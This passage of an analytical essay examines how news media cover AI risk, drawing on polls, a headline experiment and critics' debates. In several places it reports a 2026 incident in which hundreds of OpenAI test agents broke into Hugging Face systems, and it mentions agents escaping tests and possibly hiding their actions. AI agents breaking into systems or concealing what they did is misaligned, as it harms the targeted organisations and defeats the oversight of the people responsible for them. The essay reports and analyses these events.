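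They also described their work to others in simple terms. Meera, for example, told her family that she sells data and gets money for it. Anthis and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that some children say "That's AI" to dismiss something as fake.

Newspapers used somewhat different language from the public, writing relatively more about the parts of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, while Twitter users wrote more about social issues. On jobs, the words closest to the newspaper topic included "machines", "replace" and "displacing". On Twitter they included "wages" and "being replaced", which is closer to how Theusch talks about his own work. These lists only roughly summarize thousands of texts, and the newspaper sample ends more than two years before he spoke.

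The public also gets some of its vocabulary from films. "Terminator" is a typical word in a Twitter topic on science-fiction films, and Anthis and colleagues think this image of a humanlike machine is one of the hardest to change. Some readers will make the comparison even when reporters avoid it.

Professionals tended to stress either the moral benefits or the moral risks of AI. Many other people hold both views, including the 37 percent who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited.

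### Why coverage and concern can rise together

Public concern about AI and news coverage of its dangers have both grown since 2021, but this doesn't prove that the coverage caused the concern. A mass lay-off, for example, can both alarm the people who lose their jobs and give reporters a story. People can form opinions by using a chatbot at work or watching their children use one. Concern can also lead to more coverage, because editors respond to their audience.

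The timing supports the news explanation only in part. Among Americans aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out and coverage of danger increased. Simon found that AI coverage surged again in 2025, but Pew Research Center found no comparable second rise in concern in this group. Concern kept growing among adults under 30 and reached 55 percent in June 2026. If the amount of news were the main cause, older adults should also have become more worried. The kind of news people saw may have mattered more than the amount, but polls like these don't record what each person read.

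In May 2026, CBS News and YouGov found younger Americans somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) suggested that this might be because younger people knew AI better. The next month, Pew found adults under 30 just as likely as those aged 30 to 64 to expect fewer jobs. The pollsters asked different questions, so both results may be right, but familiarity with AI doesn't guarantee optimism about work.

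Researchers can isolate the effect of reading by assigning people at random to read different articles. The groups should then be alike on average in age, politics and earlier opinions, so if their answers differ, the reading is the likely cause.

### An experiment on extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used this method to test whether warnings about extinction draw people's concern away from present harms, as some critics claim. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans.

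Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: extinction, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

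The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this. Researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
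|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause extinction-type risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
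| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In every group of the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They expected both kinds of harm to have a similar impact if they happened.

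The drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the only result that fits the critics' claim. It only just missed statistical significance, so it would be wrong to ignore it. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop of that size. But all the participants in the third experiment were American, so the British participants in the second may have reacted differently.

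Five headlines are also very little compared with months of news. Participants read them and answered questions in the same survey, and Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether the effect lasted. By 2024 many participants had probably already heard warnings about extinction, so a few more headlines may have had less effect. Readers in 2026 could connect such warnings to real break-ins and might react more strongly. The control group read nothing, so part of the difference may come from reading about AI rather than about extinction in particular.

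People can rate themselves very concerned about every risk at once. Governments and newsrooms have limited money and time, so they could still neglect present harms even if readers' concern stayed the same. Hoes and Gilardi also measured how people ranked risks and whether they signed a petition, which are closer to real choices, but their article is mainly about the ratings. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

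An average can also hide opposite reactions. Sergio, a professional whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed, said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely". If the same warning frightens other readers, the average may change only slightly.

Some readers may even respond to warnings about AI by building it faster. Anthis and colleagues suggest that when people call for regulating superintelligence because it is coming, investors can take away only that it is coming and get excited. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and a public poll would not detect it because it depends on a few influential people.

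### Whom people trust about AI

There is little evidence on what audiences think of AI news. Simon cites an eight-country survey by Waqas Ejaz and colleagues, in which only about 35 percent of respondents thought the news media did a good job of giving balanced coverage of AI's risks and benefits in connection with climate change. A similar share approved of how the media investigated AI's impact on the climate. Answers varied widely between countries.

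That survey covers a very narrow subject, and respondents may have seen almost no reporting on it. Simon found that only about 0.05 percent of stories mentioned both AI and climate change. Respondents could therefore have been complaining that coverage was missing rather than bad, and they might rate reporting on chatbots or break-ins quite differently.

Recent American polls have mostly asked whom people trust to manage AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 percent agreed with neither party on AI policy. Two-thirds told CBS News and YouGov in May that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately.

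The public is also wary of AI companies. In the May poll, large majorities thought the companies were encouraging people to use AI to gain power and replace workers, though smaller majorities also thought they wanted to advance science and make tasks easier. In September, people tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

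Someone who wouldn't let OpenAI regulate itself might still believe one of its engineers who explained how an agent got out of a test. When a chief executive warns about his own product, distrustful readers may take the warning as either an admission or an advertisement. Pollsters could ask how much people trust reporters, academics, government testers, company scientists and former employees to tell the truth about AI's dangers. They would need to repeat the question with the same wording to see whether the answers change after the next resignation or break-in.

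## Whether coverage is too alarmed, too trusting or aimed at the wrong risks

Critics accuse reporters of spreading panic about AI, repeating whatever AI companies tell them, writing about extinction while AI is already hurting people, and ignoring serious warnings for years. There is a serious case for each complaint, and some articles deserve two of them.

### Panic and the movements behind it

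Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies how the press covers technology, argues against panic in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, starting with what people read. A Guardian writer said in 2023 that his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on its best cases. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that Kevin Roose's story about the Bing chatbot was among the most-read in the New York Times' history. Shallow stories also cost less to produce, the journalist Timothy B. Lee said in Asterisk Magazine, which gives editors a second reason to run them.

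Her second premise is that effective altruists and rationalists supply much of the frightening material. Reporters quote members of these movements but rarely mention the movements or their donors, so readers cannot judge how independent the warnings are. For example, she thinks a story about the Future of Life Institute's lobbying should mention that the institute received more than half a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021.

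The evidence of influence is good. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the rationalists' main online forum. Habryka claimed in 2024 that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He had a motive to exaggerate, but he named people and events that others can check.

Her evidence of panic is weaker. She cites a British analysis from early 2023 in which only 13 percent of headlines concerned positive uses of AI. The other 87 percent were not necessarily alarming, since they would include neutral headlines, such as one about a company's plans. The larger content analyses also found that most articles were not about danger. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, accepted that some coverage fits Weiss-Blatt's description. But he argued in *How news coverage, often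 uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that most research describes coverage as industry-led and generally positive.

Reporters also have a better reason than clicks to write about problems. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt in an interview that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account. A donor's support may explain how a warning reached a reporter, but it doesn't show whether the warning is correct. Weiss-Blatt largely accepts this, since she asks reporters to explain the networks behind a warning, not to denounce the warning. That request is hard to object to, and NBC News effectively did what she asks when it added a disclosure to its story on OpenAI's subpoenas.

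Other writers make the accusation less carefully. In the conservative outlet The Blaze, the retired technology entrepreneur Bernice Harvey wrote that the New York Times' treatment of rationalists and effective altruists amounted to propaganda, but she did not identify any articles.

### Company claims, and doom as advertising

Felix Simon complained to Straight Arrow that journalists tend to accept AI developers' claims. Some of the best supporting figures are old. In 2018, researchers at the Reuters Institute found that nearly 60 percent of British news articles on AI centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, Nielsen reports, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures suggest that companies often chose the subject, but they don't prove that reporters believed what they were told, since a reporter can still question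 an announcement.

Karl Bode, who writes about technology and the media, argues in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that warnings of doom are company claims too. He says they help the industry by making software sound more capable than it is, preparing the way for laws that protect existing companies, distancing executives from their own bad decisions, and distracting the public from how weak regulators are. News outlets also gain, he argues, because they get clicks without having to challenge anyone powerful.

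Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, summed up this argument in 2023 by saying that if software could take over the world, it must be amazing. In 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She noted that Sam Altman had spoken of existential risk in 2023 but he and his peers had since moved on to other threats.

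However, most of the largest companies selling AI do not promote fear of it. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that warnings of extinction come from the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly dismissed or minimised the danger. Altman began to play it down as his company grew and came under more pressure from investors and regulators. The industry also broadly opposed SB 1047, an earlier Californian safety bill, which would be odd if companies wanted fear to produce regulation. The forum's readers include many people whom Weiss-Blatt blames for the panic, but anyone can check these facts.

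The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* adds that if the warnings are marketing, they are failing with the public, which has become more worried about AI since 2021. This objection is weaker, because a company that wants money from investors and contracts from governments may not mind much if everyone else is frightened. Still, critics who call the warnings marketing would need to show that investors paid more because of them, and The Nation found no clear evidence of this. In one case where outsiders could compare a company's public and private statements, Anthropic had publicly understated how much it believed AI was speeding up its research.

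Bode also damages his argument by misdescribing Jacob Coxon's position. He writes that Coxon's primary concern was that software had become sentient and was contemplating killing everyone, but Coxon feared extinction from later systems, not current ones. Bode is right that Coxon gave no evidence that such systems would kill everyone. But Bode wrote on 24 September that nothing had changed, and by the next day OpenAI had announced a pause in training. His prediction that Congress would pass no serious regulation has held up better so far.

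### Extinction and present harms

Natasha Lennard of The Intercept argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that talk of extinction is convenient for executives whether or not they are sincere. It lets them discuss a future catastrophe instead of the harm their technology already does, such as through data centres and the use of AI in war. She also finds it suspicious that Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as people from different parties were uniting against data centres and some were demanding that schools ban AI from classrooms.

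Coxon's resignation and the summer's break-ins are a simpler explanation for the timing. The executives spoke after the break-ins and within days of the resignation, whereas opposition to data centres had been growing since at least 2025. But Lennard's main argument doesn't depend on a plan, since something can distract people even if nobody intended it to.

Some of her allies suggest mechanisms that researchers could test. Branko Marcetic's Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) carries a warning that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. People who overrate a system may also accept its mistakes. If so, a story that makes AI sound almost all-powerful can contribute to present harm even if it doesn't displace coverage of that harm.

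An essay in Undark predicted that action against the risk of extinction would mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly computer science laboratories, all of them cheap compared with undoing the damage AI does to jobs, equality and the environment. Events since then give the prediction mixed support. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but a pause in training delays a company's work and costs it money.

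Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, objects on moral grounds, as quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argues that AI systems already harm low-wage workers, disabled people and others with little power. Waiting for a threat that also endangers the most privileged person in the world, in her view, implies that the harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then. Alex Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, likewise want research and policy to concentrate on preventing people from using AI to hurt others.

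The best evidence against Lennard is the experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about extinction mostly left people's concern about present harms unchanged or slightly higher. Reporters also write much more about present harms than about extinction. This evidence won't satisfy everyone. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, another forum essay, explains that people who disagree about whether extinction is a distraction usually disagree about how likely it is. Those who think the danger is imaginary will regard any attention to it as wasted, while those who think it likely will want more.

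The experiment also doesn't answer Whittaker's argument, which is about whose suffering counts as urgent. A better answer is that the same rules can protect both groups. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues from the left that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe even if humanity survives, and objects to private companies having so much power over the future. A law requiring companies to report break-ins would help a hospital whose records an agent had copied, as well as people who fear that a later agent will do something worse.

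But a reporter who spends a week on Coxon cannot spend the same week on mortgage software that discriminates. An editor could gauge how serious this conflict is by counting the days staff spend on each subject, which reader surveys cannot measure.

### Warnings that reporters treated as fringe

The opposite complaint is that reporters were too slow to take extinction seriously. The journalist Jonathan Cook makes it most directly in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, where he writes that people in the industry had long warned of grave dangers but that their warnings tended to have little effect on the media or public debate until September 2026.

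Mark O'Connell's account is more revealing because he was one of the few reporters who listened to people who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity unless someone built in very specific safeguards. He spent months with them about a decade ago. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that turns all available matter into paper clips because its owner told it to make as many as possible. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls that he did not believe them and thought such reasoning could become "a kind of madness". He now writes that their ideas are no longer remotely fringe.

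The argument for earlier coverage is that reporters usually wait for an event. That is adequate for a danger that causes small accidents before large ones, but if a danger gives little warning, coverage will come too late. Reporters should therefore judge a warning by the quality of its argument and the size of the possible harm, even if nothing has happened yet. The Nation quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack, as unsure that there will be another warning so clear "before it's too late", because future groups of agents could be better at hiding what they had done.

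Attention to AI risk has also risen and fallen for reasons unrelated to the evidence. People have become used to chatbots, for example, but that is no reason to think later ones will be safe. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, described how, after the letters of 2023, people started using AI for work, school and birthday parties and "just stopped talking about the end of the world".

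Yet Cook's claim is too strong for 2023, when TIME printed "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. It better fits the years before ChatGPT and the quieter period from 2024 to early 2026. O'Connell's case also supports the press more than it first appears to. A reporter who listens for months and remains unconvinced has done his job, even if he later turns out to be wrong. The people O'Connell met had arguments and thought experiments, but at that time they had no incidents to point to.

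Specialists can also be poor forecasters. The science writer Philip Ball says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Reporters who believed every such prediction would often have misled their readers.

### Alarmed and credulous at once

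In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told the Financial Times that AI would completely absorb white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months. In May the University of Technology Sydney published a commentary criticizing the business and technology press for running the forecast again (UTS, 2026). An article that only repeats the forecast frightens accountants and lawyers, and also leads Microsoft's customers to expect that its products will soon replace expensive staff. Weiss-Blatt's criticism of panic and Simon's criticism of credulity would both apply to such an article.

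A reporter could correct both faults by asking what evidence Suleyman had, which tasks he meant and, by May, what had happened to lawyers' and accountants' jobs in the three months since he spoke. His deadline falls between February and August 2027, so an editor could also schedule a follow-up.

The same thing happened with estimates of extinction risk. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a group that campaigns against AI, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". A journalist who prints Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent without asking how he reached it alarms readers by being too trusting.

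Weiss-Blatt and Bode disagree more deeply about who is responsible. She mainly blames movements that want to slow AI down, while he blames companies that want to sell it. Their accounts overlap on Altman, whom Weiss-Blatt's earlier Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, lists under "AI Panic Marketing". But her evidence is a problem for Bode's account, because if company founders took these ideas from an online forum before they had a product, they probably believe at least some of what they say, though they may still profit from it.

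She and Cook disagree less than it seems, because they mostly describe different years and because a topic can get many stories but little serious attention. A hundred articles in 2023 could have repeated a warning without any examining how the disaster would happen.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* avoids both faults. Its author questions the percentages because nobody has a sound method for calculating them, and compares the habit of citing them to the way venture capitalists bet on wild promises. He also quotes Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, who thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found Coxon's account of thinking inside the laboratories plausible and disturbing. The author warns fellow critics on the left against dismissing the story by reflex.

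### Staff who resign, and what a motive proves

The marketing explanation fits chief executives, who speak for their companies and choose when to do so, much better than it fits staff who resign. Coxon attacked both his former employers, and The Nation notes that those who called his thread a publicity stunt never clearly explained how it could be marketing for Anthropic. Zoe Hitzig, who left OpenAI in early 2026, had a complaint that was unlikely to impress investors. She feared that advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users, according to RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026).

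A resignation may still make a company's product sound powerful, but that wouldn't explain why the person resigned. Ball's objection is stronger here because it can hold even if staff are sincere. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to seek jobs building it, and they then work alongside colleagues who share that belief.

Sincere warnings can also be too vague to check. RealClearWorld criticised a departing researcher, Mrinank Sharma, for writing that "the world is in peril" without saying what the peril was or how it would unfold. Emily Forlini (2026) faulted Coxon in the headline of *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* for not saying what people should do about the danger. Her article is evidence against the claim that the whole press admired him uncritically, although good advice on what to do would not have shown that he was right about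 the danger.

A speaker's motive can't make a claim false, but it matters, most of all when readers have only the speaker's word. They need to consider how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it weren't true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. The company that made the model profits from making it sound powerful, so it would announce a danger 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. After an announcement, the reader should raise the estimate only to about 13 percent.

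Suppose instead that an employee resigns over the model, and that employees would do this 30 percent of the time if the danger were real and 5 percent if it were not. Her estimate should rise to 40 percent. If Ball is right about staff, the 5 percent might be 20 percent, in which case her estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. These numbers are invented. The same method applies to people who deny a danger, such as Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips.

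A company's motives for disclosing an incident matter much less once outsiders can examine the evidence. OpenAI may have had several reasons to disclose the Hugging Face attack, but METR read the agents' transcripts and could check OpenAI's account against them.

### Reporting one announcement well

OpenAI's July announcement about the Hugging Face attack is a good test case, because METR's much fuller report in August shows what reporters should have asked at first.

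In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt recommends that newsrooms ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. She also wants reporters to explain what AI can actually do, avoid attributing human motives to it, and quote balanced people who give evidence. At a Reuters Institute conference in March 2026, two investigative specialists gave more practical advice, according to *AI και το μέλλον των ειδήσεων* in the Greek newspaper Χανιώτικα Νέα. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism suggested approaching lower-paid workers at technology companies, who may be more willing to talk. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center said that investigating people's claims further can lead to new stories.

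Weiss-Blatt's questions about money should apply equally to a company that calls its product safe. Her preference for balanced voices needs some caution, since a moderate forecast can rest on as little evidence as an extreme one. Her advice on describing AI in human terms is sensible but hard to put into practice. The Nation, for example, described the agents as apparently thrilled by their collective powers, then reminded readers that software cannot feel excitement. A reporter can avoid the problem by describing the messages the agents exchanged and the systems they entered.

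For the July announcement, four questions would have done most of the work:

| Question | What to ask in July | What outsiders learned later |
|---|---|---|
| What was measured? | How many agents took part, for how long, and are the records complete? | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack |
| By whom? | Who has read the records, and who selected them? | OpenAI chose the first transcripts METR saw, then supplied many more |
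| Compared with what? | How many similar tests ended without a break-in? | Still unknown |
| Who disagrees? | Does Hugging Face's account match, and do outside specialists accept the explanation? | METR rejected OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked |

If the company won't answer, the story should say so. One sentence is enough: "OpenAI based this account on its own records, which no outsider has examined, and would not say how many agents took part."

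The most serious gap is the missing total number of tests. Without it, the count of more than 80 cases in California's lawsuit can't show how often OpenAI loses control of its agents. Eighty cases in a thousand tests would suggest a very different problem from 80 in a million. A reporter should also ask whether ordinary human hackers could have exploited the same weaknesses. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* blames the breach largely on poor security. That explanation is more convincing if ordinary hackers could easily have got in, but if they could not, the agents' abilities deserve more of the attention.

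The specialists disagree mostly about what the attack means, not about whether it happened. Cotra wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The computer scientist Cal Newport says in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build the uncontrollable systems that Anthropic's staff fear. Others told The Nation's readers to worry about people deliberately directing a similar group of agents at a water plant. A good story would report the break-in as a fact and attribute each conclusion to whoever drew it.

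It would also need follow-up reporting. Any newspaper that printed OpenAI's first explanation of the attack in July should also have reported METR's correction in August.
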